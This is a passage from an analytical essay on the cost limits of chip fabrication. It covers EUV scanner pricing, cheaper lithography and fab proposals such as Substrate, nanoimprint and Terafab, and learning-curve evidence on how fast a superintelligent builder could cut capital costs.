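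A newcomer with unlimited money could outbid other customers for some of these machines, but it could not buy several hundred in 2027 because that many won't exist.

### Low volume or irreducible precision

An EUV scanner sold for about €240 million on average in 2025, and optimists about cost can point out that this price includes a large profit. When the NXE line went from 160 to 220 wafers an hour, the price rose to match, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. ASML has also agreed further value-based price increases with its main customers, and its finance chief says in Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the full effect will show from 2028.

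Sales volume also matters, because higher sales spread fixed costs over more machines. The same finance chief named this as one reason why ASML's gross margin should rise from 52.8 percent in 2025 to about 56 percent in 2026. More profitable upgrades and a more profitable mix of machines also contribute, so volume must account for only part of the increase.

Hard disks are a more striking example of how mass production lowers the price of precise machines. The arm in a modern disk drive keeps its head on tracks about 50 nanometers apart, and the head flies a nanometer or two above the disk. Manufacturers sell these drives for a few hundred dollars or less because they make them by the million. The comparison is loose, since the head follows marks on its own disk, while a scanner has to put a pattern in the right place across a 300-millimeter wafer using stages that weigh many kilograms. But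 disk drives do show that a mechanism accurate to a few nanometers can be cheap.

Sceptics can point to how long each generation of scanner has taken. ASML's *Making EUV* dates the first small prototype team to 2001. Prototypes reached two research centers in 2006, one of them printed the first full-size test chips in 2008, and a pre-production model followed in 2010. ASML did not ship its first machine for high-volume production until 2018. The high-NA program then took more than ten years, even though ASML already knew how to make EUV light. Intel now uses high-NA machines in production, but Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) counts only ten machines in operation, at four customers. Bits&Chips reports that the machines still break down or need maintenance more often than mature equipment.

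ASML's older DUV scanners also suggest a limit to how far volume and experience can reduce costs at this scale. *ASML 2025* (Li, 2026) attributes 48 percent of the company's machine revenue to EUV. Dividing the other 52 percent by the 279 DUV scanners sold that year gives an average price of at most €46 million. These machines have much looser tolerances than EUV scanners and have been refined for decades, and ASML makes nearly six times as many of them, but they still cost tens of millions of euros each. However, 279 is a tiny number by the standards of ordinary manufacturing, and the price includes a substantial profit.

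The evidence on cost fits the optimists' reading better. The tolerances are real, but physics doesn't set the price of a mirror with 0.14 nanometers of error, and much of the money goes to profit, research and slow work on small batches. The time needed for rounds of polishing, months of calibration and years of fixing breakdowns looks much harder to cut than the labor. A newcomer would at least know that tin droplets work, which ASML had to find out by comparing alternatives.

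Cheaper scanners alone would reduce the price of a fab only modestly. If EUV scanners fell to the average price of DUV ones, about a fifth of today's EUV price, and all of the $4 billion of lithography in a $20 billion fab fell in proportion, the owner would save $3.2 billion, or 16 percent. For a much larger saving, etching and deposition tools would have to become cheaper as well. They don't need EUV mirrors, so hard limits probably account for even less of their prices.

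### Chips that need no EUV

A builder could also do without EUV scanners. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips, introduced in 2018, using only DUV light. Chip generation names no longer match any real dimension, so these chips did not need 7-nanometer lines. But their densest layers were still too fine for a single DUV exposure, so TSMC had to split each of those layers' patterns over several exposures.

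Suppose a layer takes four passes on an immersion scanner. Each of ASML's 2027 immersion scanners should process 330 wafers an hour, enough to finish 82 layers, so matching an EUV scanner that processes 230 wafers an hour would take almost three. At the average DUV price, three would cost about €140 million, less than the EUV machine. But immersion scanners cost more than that average, and each extra pass needs its own etching and often deposition, steps that chipmakers buy EUV partly to avoid. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, twice as many as its NXE EUV machines, though exporting immersion scanners from the European Union requires a license.

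Comparing two of Nvidia's AI chips gives an idea of the performance lost without EUV. TSMC made the A100, from 2020, with a 7-nanometer process that doesn't use EUV, and the H100 with a later process that does.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimeter | 66 million | 98 million |
| Operations per second (16-bit) | 312 trillion | about 990 trillion |
| Power | 400 watts | 700 watts |

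The newer chip does about 1.8 times as much work per watt and about three times as much in total. Density rose only 1.5-fold, so much of the gain came from better design and higher power. A superintelligent builder could apply better design to the older process too.

The gap has widened since then. TSMC has advertised power savings of roughly 25 to 30 percent at the same speed for each of its three major generations after 7 nanometers, down to 2 nanometers. Together, these savings mean that a 7-nanometer chip would use about two and a half to three times as much electricity as a 2-nanometer chip for the same calculation. That is a serious handicap for a company selling computing in a competitive market, but it may be tolerable for a whole automated economy, since Binder's calculation still gives a doubling time of 1.5 years when both robots and computers cost ten times as much as he expects.

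Many chips in an industrial base could be older still. The PAS 5500, a scanner family that ASML introduced in the early 1990s, helps produce about two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones, and nearly all of these machines still work. Copying one would take effort, because some of the engineers who understood them have retired, and ASML itself has had to recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts to keep them running. But the versions that use 365-nanometer light can tolerate an error of 26 nanometers and still form a sharp image, while EUV machines can tolerate less than 1 nanometer.

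## Attempts to build a cheaper chip plant

Several companies are trying to print chips with cheaper machines or in simpler buildings. They rely on human engineers, so their results set no upper limit on what a superintelligent builder could achieve. But their attempts show where industry experts see waste, and how much of a promised saving remains when a machine has to run all day in a factory.

Fabs still wastefully use yellow lighting around their lithography machines, although it stopped protecting the light-sensitive coating decades ago, according to *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Chipmakers fear that any change could lower their yield, and they have little reason to take the risk when one EUV scanner can help produce more than $650 million worth of wafers a year.

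### The most a cheaper scanner can save

Most of these projects aim at lithography. A short formula gives the share of a fab's capital cost that cheaper lithography tools would save if nothing else changed:

saving = t × l × (1 − 1/k)

Here t is the share of capital cost that goes to tools, l is lithography's share of tool spending, and k is how many times cheaper lithography tools become. If tools are 75 percent of the cost, lithography is a quarter of that, and scanners become ten times cheaper, the saving is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 17 percent. If lithography is instead a fifth of the whole plant's cost, the share used earlier for a $20 billion fab, the saving is 18 percent, and it would rise only to about 20 percent if scanners were free.

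The table shows what else would have to change to cut the cost of a fab from $20 billion ($15 billion for tools and $5 billion for the building) to $2 billion.

| Change | Remaining cost |
|---|---|
| Scanners 10 times cheaper | $16.6 billion |
| All tools 10 times cheaper | $6.5 billion |
| All tools 10 times cheaper, building at half price | $4 billion |
| All tools 15 times cheaper, building 5 times cheaper | $2 billion |

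At today's prices, the building alone costs more than twice the $2 billion target, so cutting the plant's cost tenfold would require a cheap building as well as cheap etchers, deposition chambers and pumps.

The formula leaves out one indirect saving. With a scanner that could print every layer in one pass, a fab would need fewer etching and deposition tools, because repeated exposures require extra rounds of both steps. Eliminating a fifth of the etching and deposition tools would save another $1.1 to 1.6 billion on a $20 billion fab.

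### X-rays from an accelerator

Substrate, a startup in San Francisco, wants to build its own scanner and the fabs that would use it. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* that the company aims to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by the end of the decade.

A $10,000 wafer would be a third to a half cheaper than today's advanced wafers, which sell for $15,000 to $20,000. That is roughly in line with the 50 percent cut that Patel and colleagues list among the company's claims. The cut is tenfold only when compared with the $100,000 figure, which only makes sense as a forecast of what a wafer would cost around 2030 with conventional methods.

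Substrate replaces the exploding tin droplets with a particle accelerator. In one common design, electrons travel at almost the speed of light past a row of magnets whose poles alternate. The magnets shake the electrons from side to side, and the electrons give off a narrow beam of X-rays with the wavelength

λ = (λᵤ / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

λᵤ is the distance after which the row of magnets repeats, γ is the electron's total energy divided by its energy at rest, and K measures how hard the magnets shake it. With magnets that repeat every 2 centimeters and a K of 1, electrons with an energy of about 540 million electronvolts emit EUV light at 13.5 nanometers. At 780 million, the wavelength is 6.5 nanometers. The operator can therefore choose the wavelength, while a tin plasma gives off most of its useful light close to 13.5 nanometers.

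A shorter wavelength makes some parts of the scanner easier to build and others harder. At 6.5 nanometers, the optics can print the same features while gathering a cone of light about half as wide, but any mirrors have to be twice as accurate. Each photon carries twice the energy, so a given dose contains half as many photons. By the same calculation as for EUV, a 12-nanometer feature would absorb about 280 photons at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter. Printing it as reliably as EUV prints a 13-nanometer feature would take a dose of about 73 millijoules per square centimeter.

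Substrate has not disclosed its wavelength, so nobody outside the company can say which of these figures apply. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* describes an accelerator built into the lithography machine, but Patel and colleagues describe a light source on the scale of an entire fab. A source that large pays off only if it feeds many scanners. heise online also notes that Substrate does not mention masks. Its machine might instead use a thin beam to draw each pattern directly onto the wafer, as electron-beam machines do, but those are still too slow for mass production after more than 20 years of development.

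Substrate has published images of patterns from a prototype, along with some measurements. The table lists Substrate's figures next to the comparisons from the SemiAnalysis article.

| Measure | Substrate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from one line to the next | 36 nm | 20–22 nm, the target for the coming chip generations |
| Misalignment between layers | 1.6 nm | about 0.9 nm on ASML's latest EUV machines |
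| Variation in line width across a wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm on ASML's NXE:3800E |

The lines are 12 nanometers wide, about as fine as high-NA EUV can print, but the gaps between them are twice as wide. The line-width figure is better than fabs can usually measure. Patel and colleagues call the claims extraordinary and the evidence scarce, but they report that outside contacts consider the machine genuine. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, but says the analysts who assessed the technology had no access to the company's confidential information.

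They put the price of Substrate's machine at very roughly $40 million, against $400 million for a high-NA scanner. Yet even under the most favorable assumptions, their own model of a 5-nanometer process makes the finished wafer only 25 percent cheaper, because most of the wafer's cost comes from things other than this machine. That figure fits the ceiling calculation once the savings from passes a fab could skip are added.

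Even the 25 percent may be too high. When a pattern is split over several steps, well-controlled deposition and etching can smooth the rough edges left by exposure. Fabs might keep some of those steps to improve yield, even with a scanner that could print the pattern without them. X-rays can also pass through the coating and damage the transistors underneath. In addition, no scanner can correct the distortion that hot process steps cause in a wafer.

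Patel and colleagues expect that, in the best case, Substrate will need another two years of process development from October 2025, then a year for customers to design chips and a year to raise output. Even if Substrate were on schedule, it would have no customers' chips in late 2026, midway through the first stage. The company hopes to have the first finished designs ready for manufacture in 2028. It had around 50 people when it announced its plans.

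Other startups are working on similar light sources. Inversion Semiconductor, also in San Francisco, uses a laser to turn gas into a plasma that accelerates electrons over a short distance. According to 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026), the company says this could make chip production 15 times faster, but that a test machine is still years away. The laser alone is about 30 meters long. Inversion has $500,000 from investors and shares a $750,000 government award with a national laboratory, while ASML spends about $5 billion a year on research. A third company, xLight, plans an accelerator outside the fab that would supply light to up to 20 EUV scanners. Patel and colleagues expect this to improve existing scanners only gradually, because the moving stages and the heat in the mirrors would soon limit further gains.

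### Stamping patterns instead of projecting them

Nanoimprint lithography avoids the expensive light source. A machine places tiny drops of liquid resin on the wafer, presses a patterned mask into them, hardens the resin with ultraviolet light, and peels the mask off. The fineness of the pattern depends on the mask rather than the wavelength of the light, so the machine doesn't need tin plasma or near-perfect mirrors.

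Canon began selling a nanoimprint lithography machine in October 2023. It prints lines 14 nanometers wide, close to what a standard EUV scanner can do. Canon says it uses about a tenth of the energy of EUV exposure, and its chief executive promised a price with one digit fewer than ASML's.

Imprint machines are slower than EUV scanners, which reduces that saving. In technical papers, Canon has reported around 80 wafers an hour from a cluster of four imprint stations. Each station spends three minutes on a wafer, or about two seconds on each of some 90 areas. The resin needs most of that time to flow into the pattern, and rushing it traps bubbles that become defects. Matching an EUV scanner at 220 wafers an hour would take 2.75 clusters. If a cluster costs a tenth as much as the scanner, the fab saves 72 percent on lithography instead of 90 percent, and its total capital cost falls by about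 14 percent.

The larger difficulty is that the mask presses against the wafer. A speck of dust under the mask spoils the pattern and may damage the mask, which then repeats the flaw on every later wafer. An imprint mask also needs a pattern as fine as the one on the chip, while a scanner's mask can be four times as coarse because the scanner shrinks the image fourfold. In Canon's tests, the layers lined up to within about 3 nanometers, compared with about 0.9 for EUV.

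Memory chips are the easiest place to start using nanoimprint, because their spare cells can replace faulty ones. Canon delivered a machine to Toshiba's memory plant in Yokkaichi in 2017, but this had not led to mass production by the commercial launch in 2023. Canon shipped another to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Nanoimprint has a real machine with a known speed, which Substrate lacks, but defects and alignment problems have kept it from replacing EUV in leading-edge processors.

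### A fab without a cleanroom

Elon Musk's idea for a cheaper fab is to keep wafers in small sealed enclosures from the first step to the last, so that nobody would have to clean the air in the rest of the hall. In a January 2026 interview, he bet that Tesla would have a 2-nanometer fab in which he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar.

Today's fabs already do much of this. Engineers at Hewlett-Packard developed a sealed wafer box in the early 1980s, and every modern fab for 300-millimeter wafers uses a descendant of it. These carriers hold up to 25 wafers, often in dry nitrogen. At each process tool, the carrier docks against the door of a small chamber with its own filtered air, and a robot arm takes the wafers out. In normal operation, the wafers hardly ever touch the air of the hall, so the hall can be less clean than the enclosures.

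The hall still has to be fairly clean because technicians open the tools to repair them, and particles that get in may land on the next wafer. A builder with robots could enclose the repair work too, but the fab would still need chilled water, exhaust pipes, chemical lines and a low-vibration floor. Even on the generous assumption that an ordinary hall would halve the cost of all the services in a $20 billion fab, it would save $1.4 to 2 billion.

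Musk's plans have since grown into Terafab, a chip complex in Grimes County, Texas, led by SpaceX and Tesla. Terafab AI's *Description of Eligible Property*, part of an application for a state tax break, lists conventional chip plant equipment, including clean rooms, their air filtration, and lithography, etching and deposition tools. The list shows that the company is not counting on the idea, but it doesn't prove that Musk has dropped it, because such lists tend to include anything that might qualify for the tax break.

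### What Terafab's totals cover

Press reports have given Terafab at least four different prices, which cover different things.

| Amount | Announced | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $20–25 billion | March 2026 | A fab in Austin, beginning with a research fab |
| $16.8 billion | August 2026 | The first phase in Grimes County |
| $55 billion | May 2026 | The initial phases in Grimes County |
| $119 billion | May 2026 | All the phases in Grimes County |

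The Real Deal (2026) reported that the plan announced in March was to start with 2 million square feet of research space. EVXL's *Tesla and SpaceX Launch Terafab Chip Factory in Austin With No Timeline* (2026) noted that Tesla's spending plan for the year did not include the money. The $16.8 billion figure comes from the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). It is the smallest figure only because it covers the least, so it does not show that the plant has become cheaper.

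The state applications show what makes up the larger totals. Terafab's *Project Description* divides the site into up to four phases, each able to make chips on its own. The second phase costs $23.8 billion in one school district and $14.8 billion in another. Adding the $16.8 billion first phase gives $55.4 billion, which matches the figure for the initial phases. The other $64 billion would pay for two later phases, and the state doesn't expect construction of the last one to start until 2035, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026).

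These sums also cover things other than a fab, including gas turbines, a chip packaging plant, AI servers and a test facility for computers in space. Almost none of the money is firmly committed. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026), a skeptical investment newsletter, found that the agreement with the county requires only $5 billion of investment by the end of 2030, and that SpaceX could withdraw in mid-2026 for about $10 million.

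Reports that Terafab will use Intel's manufacturing process are partly right. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* says the first phase should run on Intel's next-generation 14A process. But capefearadvisors could find no signed license as of July 2026, and SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Electrek (2026), warns that neither Tesla nor Intel has any obligation to stay in the project. Tesla has hired a 17-year Intel veteran to direct the project.

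The evidence for standard tools is stronger. Besides the list in the tax application, the Texas Comptroller cites press reports that the companies approached Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, the main makers of etching and deposition tools. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports that Musk said in October that these suppliers were speeding up their shipments. He aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, a date he calls highly aspirational. This schedule explains the choice of tools, because a builder that wants chips in two years has no time to invent its own scanner. ASML needed 17 years to get from its first prototype team to a mass-production machine.

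Terafab has also told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for processors. That is about 40 times the planned capacity of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus's new factory, according to 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026). At the capital intensity of TSMC's Arizona plan, about $67,000 per yearly wafer, the processor wafers alone would need $240 billion of plant, twice the largest total in the filings, $119 billion. The gap is more likely a difference in scope than a promise of radically cheaper fabs. The $119 billion probably doesn't cover a million wafers a month, since the project description says later expansion could go far beyond it. Suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand, according to Hsiao's *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (2026).

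The companies behind Terafab promise savings mostly in time. With design, masks, wafers and packaging on one site, they expect to test new designs sooner and depend less on others. They also told Texas that without the tax break their return would fall below their minimum and they would probably build elsewhere. Every applicant for a tax break has reason to say this, but the claim is hard to reconcile with a plant that costs a fraction of what competitors' plants cost.

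### The Minimal Fab

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology has built a very small version of what Musk described. Its Minimal Fab processes wafers 12.5 millimeters across. Each wafer travels in a sealed capsule between machines 30 centimeters wide, which stand in an ordinary room. The lithography machine draws the pattern directly onto the wafer, so a customer who wants ten chips doesn't have to pay for masks.

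The project's founders aimed to build a complete line for 500 million yen ($3.3 million at 150 yen to the dollar), a thousandth of the 500 billion yen they gave as the cost of a large fab. They also designed each machine to finish its step in about a minute.

The line costs a thousandth as much as a conventional fab, but its wafers are also much smaller. A 300-millimeter wafer has 576 times the area, so a line that finished one small wafer every minute, nonstop, would produce the equivalent of about 900 large wafers a year. That works out to $3,700 of capital per large wafer a year, far below the $67,000 for a leading-edge fab. But a wafer visits many machines more than once. If it needs 300 one-minute steps on a line of 60 machines, the line can finish only one every five minutes, and the capital cost rises to about $18,000. This is close to the figure for TSMC's planned Dresden fab, which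 is meant to make chips with far finer features. Some steps also take much longer than a minute, such as growing a layer of oxide, which is no faster on a small wafer.

The Minimal Fab differs from a leading-edge fab mainly in the size of its transistors. It prints features of about half a micrometer, similar to those of the mid-1990s. Intel's Pentium processors of 1994 had about 22,000 transistors per square millimeter, compared with 98 million on Nvidia's H100. Even with the one-minute figure, the Minimal Fab needs roughly 240 times as much capital per transistor as a leading-edge fab.

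This hardly matters for sensors, prototypes and simple control chips, and a newcomer could start making chips with a few million dollars instead of billions. The institute and its partners have made working circuits this way without a cleanroom, but only with features about 40 times as wide as those that EUV machines print. Much smaller particles can ruin EUV-printed features.

### All the savings together

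Suppose all of this worked in a leading-edge fab, with Substrate's machine as cheap as SemiAnalysis guesses and Musk's hall as dirty as he wants to allow.

| Change | Saving on a $20 billion fab | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners 10 times cheaper | $3.4–3.6 billion | Prototype images; imprint machines on sale |
| A fifth fewer etching and deposition tools | $1.1–1.6 billion | EUV already saves some passes |
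| Half the cost of services | $1.4–2 billion | Sealed carriers in every large fab; no cleanroom only in the Minimal Fab |

The fab would still cost $13 billion to $14 billion, about a third less, and most of that saving depends on a scanner that nobody has yet run in production.

Making all the etching and deposition tools ten times cheaper would save $5 to 7 billion, about as much as the three changes combined. These tools get less attention than the scanner, partly because several companies already compete to sell them, but a builder seeking a much cheaper fab would save more by starting with them.

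## Learning curves and superhuman learners

Most manufactured goods become cheaper gradually, as firms make more of them and find out where the waste is. A builder that wants etchers, scanners and buildings at a tenth of today's price therefore doesn't need a brilliant new design for each. Forecasts of very fast industrial growth often rely on this pattern of learning through production, and some assume that a superintelligent builder would learn faster than human industry does.

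### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed US aircraft production during World War II, proposed that the cost of making an airplane falls as a power of the number already made:

C(x) = C₁x⁻ᵇ

Here x is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the learning rate, the fraction saved at each doubling, is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Wright's airplanes had a learning rate of about 20 percent, which means b is about 0.32 and the 200th plane costs about 80 percent as much as the 100th.

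Cost falls tenfold when x⁻ᵇ = 1/10, which requires cumulative production to grow by a factor of 10^(1/b), or about 1,300 at a learning rate of 20 percent. Small differences in the learning rate change this factor a great deal.

| Learning rate | Doublings for a tenfold fall in cost | Increase in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 3.8 million times |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,300 times |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88 times |
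| 50% | 3.3 | 10 times |

A new product's cumulative output doubles quickly at first, because the early doublings require few units. An industry that makes few units may never get far down the learning curve. Suppose that ASML has built 300 EUV scanners so far. At a 20 percent learning rate, the cost of a scanner would fall to a tenth of its current level after ASML had built about 380,000. That would take some 3,500 years at the rate of 110 a year that ASML was studying for 2028.

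*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Most people who now use his formula apply it more broadly, including to transistors and solar panels, whose designs change constantly. Their curves therefore mix the effects of factory-floor practice with those of research, larger factories and better equipment.

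### A test on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with five other formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year, they fitted every formula only to data from earlier years, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

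Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production, was nearly as accurate. A third formula, which uses only the current year's production, did worse over short periods. This suggests that past production helps predict cost beyond the effect of current economies of scale.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g and cost falls at a rate m, then

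x = Aeᵍᵗ and C = Be⁻ᵐᵗ

where A and B are constants. Eliminating the time t gives Wright's law with b = m/g. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that the values of b in their data matched m/g closely. A good fit to Wright's law therefore doesn't show that production made the cost fall. Time might have done it, with research elsewhere in the economy lowering costs while production happened to grow.

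The two laws predict very different cost declines for a builder that expands much faster than human industry. If a product's cumulative production doubles every three years and its cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, the cost falls about 7 percent a year. If a newcomer instead doubles cumulative production every year, Wright's law implies a tenfold fall in cost in about 10 years, while Moore's law still implies 31 years. Nagy and colleagues could not determine which law is right because their data contain too few sudden changes in production growth. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better.

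Neither law is precise over long periods. Using solar data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### Practice, investment and research

Production data from World War II contain sudden changes that ordinary data lack. The needs of the battlefield, not falling prices, determined how many tanks and aircraft the United States ordered, and the orders rose steeply and then dropped. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses these changes to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the next spring, but the labor hours per car kept falling more or less steadily. Cumulative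 production was still rising, so experience explains the decline in labor hours better than the monthly rate of output does.

They analyzed three sets of wartime records, allowing in each for a time trend that lowers costs whether or not a firm makes anything. The last column below shows how much production it would take to cut costs tenfold if experience alone lowered them.

| Wartime records | Learning rate from experience | Share of the fall due to the time trend | Production for a tenfold fall |
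|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 14% | 33% | 40,000 times |
| Total cost of over 500 products | 4% | 60% | over a billion billion times |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% | 2.7 billion times |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally. So making more of something lowers its cost, but by less than a simple learning curve implies. The estimates vary widely between products, and the estimate for contract prices is fragile because the effect of experience disappeared in one of their checks.

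The lower two rows are probably the better guide to capital cost. The familiar 20 percent comes largely from counting labor hours, and a builder with free labor gains nothing directly from needing fewer hours. The comparison is rough because the labor records cover mostly aircraft, which improved unusually fast.

The Liberty ships are the best-known case of supposed learning by doing. American yards built more than 2,400 of these cargo ships to a standard design by the end of 1944, and the labor per ship fell steeply. A 1965 analysis attributed the fall to learning by the workers and yards. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) used records of the yards' equipment from the National Archives. The estimates of learning changed substantially once he included investment in equipment, and according to Lafond and colleagues, most of the gain came from the extra capital.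 Thompson also found that part of the gain came from a decline in quality.

Learning curves can mislead anyone who uses them to predict cheaper plant and equipment. If a shipyard saves labor by buying more machinery, its learning curve slopes downward while its capital cost per ship may be rising. The decline then comes from spending on capital, so it isn't evidence that capital itself gets cheaper with practice.

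Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) found in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* that public and private research was the most important cause of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. They wrote a formula for a panel's cost in terms of measurable quantities such as its efficiency, and used it to calculate how much each change had saved. They then attributed the changes to research, larger factories or learning by doing. Larger factories became nearly as important as research after 2001, and learning by doing contributed less than either.

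Other solar studies keep the learning curve but add variables to it. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cites a comparison in which the learning rate from production fell from 21 percent to 15.6 percent in a model with three factors. At the lower rate, cumulative production must grow about 12,000-fold, rather than about 870-fold, for cost to fall tenfold.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that production matters less for lowering costs than Wright's law implies, and that research and investment matter more. An AI could do the research without waiting for more units to be produced, but it would still have to build the larger factories.

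A superhuman learner could also spread what it learned much faster than people do. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study of a car plant where defects per car fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks. Workers on the second shift did not start with a high defect rate, even though they had watched the first shift for only a week. Much of what the first shift had learned was evidently easy to pass on or already built into the plant. Learning spreads more slowly between countries. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that a substantial part of the learning in renewable energy crosses borders within a few years. Copies of one AI system could share every lesson the same day. For a builder with a hundred plants, the cumulative output in Wright's law would then be the total for all of them.

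### Estimates for a robot economy

*The industrial explosion*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe as a rough research note, uses experience curves to estimate how quickly robot-built industry would speed up. If robots become twice as easy to make, a population of robots that builds more robots grows twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore want to know how many times production has to double before cost halves. They have no trustworthy data for robots, so they use data from other industries.

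| Sector | Doublings to halve the cost | Equivalent learning rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Bloom and co-authors |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Bloom and co-authors |
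| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Bloom and co-authors |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest, without raw data |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the number takes a year to double at first, ten doublings would take ten years without learning, 5.4 years if the cost of a robot halves after every five doublings, and 3.9 years if it halves after every three. These times assume that only the cost of robots limits growth, so they leave out the months it takes to build a factory.

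Unlike the other figures, the three from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compare progress with research effort. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this difference in a footnote to *The industrial explosion*. They assume that each doubling of the robot population would also double the total robot research ever done, which they consider roughly reasonable.

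The difference explains the extreme value for Moore's law. The 2020 paper counts transistors per chip, which grew about 35 percent a year while research effort grew about 7 percent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.2, so one doubling of cumulative research went with a 32-fold increase in transistors per chip. The hardware row, which includes transistors and memory chips, is based on units produced. It shows costs falling by 24 to 50 percent with each doubling of production, not by the 97 percent that the 32-fold increase might suggest.

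Even a correct learning rate for transistors would be little help in estimating the price of a fab. The capital cost per transistor fell more than 3,000-fold after 1971, while the price of a fab rose about 5,000-fold. The industry got better at making transistors partly by building more expensive fabs.

In an appendix, Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate the curves across a billionfold increase in humanoid robots, from the fewer than 100,000 built so far to the roughly 100 trillion that the sunlight reaching Earth could power. If the doubling time starts at a year and falls along the curve, it ends at a few days on their conservative assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the aggressive one. No factory could double that fast, so the aggressive case mainly shows that the curves must stop holding at some point. By comparison, the leanest solar power systems in Binder's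 calculations take at least ten days to double.

Davidson and Hadshar also warn that other kinds of capital may have less favorable curves and hold the robots back. They are right to worry, because the world has made very few humanoid robots so far but a great many machine tools, steel mills and buildings, so cumulative production of these is much harder to double. Doubling it for steel, for example, means making as much again as the world has ever made. If an economy eventually made a thousand times as much of every capital good as people have made so far, each good would go through about ten doublings. If costs fell 20 percent with each doubling, capital goods would then cost about a tenth of what they do now. But that saving comes after the expansion, so a newcomer building one plant can't count on it.

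### Three ways to be a better learner

All these estimates come from human industry. A superintelligent builder might do better by learning more from each unit it makes, by following a steeper curve, or by using theory and simulation in place of production.

If a builder learns s times as much from each unit, then x units teach it as much as sx units teach human engineers:

C(x) = C₁(sx)⁻ᵇ

If a builder learns s times as much from each unit, the cost is multiplied by a constant s⁻ᵇ, where b is the learning curve's exponent, and the learning rate doesn't change. With s = 10 and a 20 percent learning rate, this factor is 0.48, a one-time cut of roughly half. To cut the cost tenfold this way, the builder would have to learn about 1,300 times as much from each unit.

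A steeper curve has a larger value of b, and its advantage grows with every doubling. The table gives costs as a percentage of the starting cost.

| Learner | After 10 times the production | After 1,000 times | After 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human industry, 20% learning rate | 48% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Ten times the learning per unit | 23% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Steeper curve, 40% learning rate | 18% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

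The two kinds of better learner have similar costs over the first tenfold increase in production, so early results from an AI-run factory might not be enough to tell which kind it is. After a thousandfold increase, their costs differ by a factor of eight. The last figure in the bottom row is probably unreachable for most goods, because it would be below the cost of their energy and materials.

Davidson defended the one-time shift in an online discussion of the essay. His intuition was that a superintelligence would learn perhaps ten times as much from each experiment and unit produced. After that one-time gain, Wright's law would continue as before. If human-level engineers needed 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month, a superintelligence would need 10 billion.

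A commenter objected that smarter systems should need fewer doublings to halve the cost, and asked Davidson to imagine mediocre ten-year-olds running a robot company with their wealthy parents' money. The commenter doubted that they would match Tesla's costs after building ten times as many robots. Davidson agreed, but he thought the children would stop improving at some point. By the same reasoning, human engineers might stop improving at a point where a superintelligence would not.

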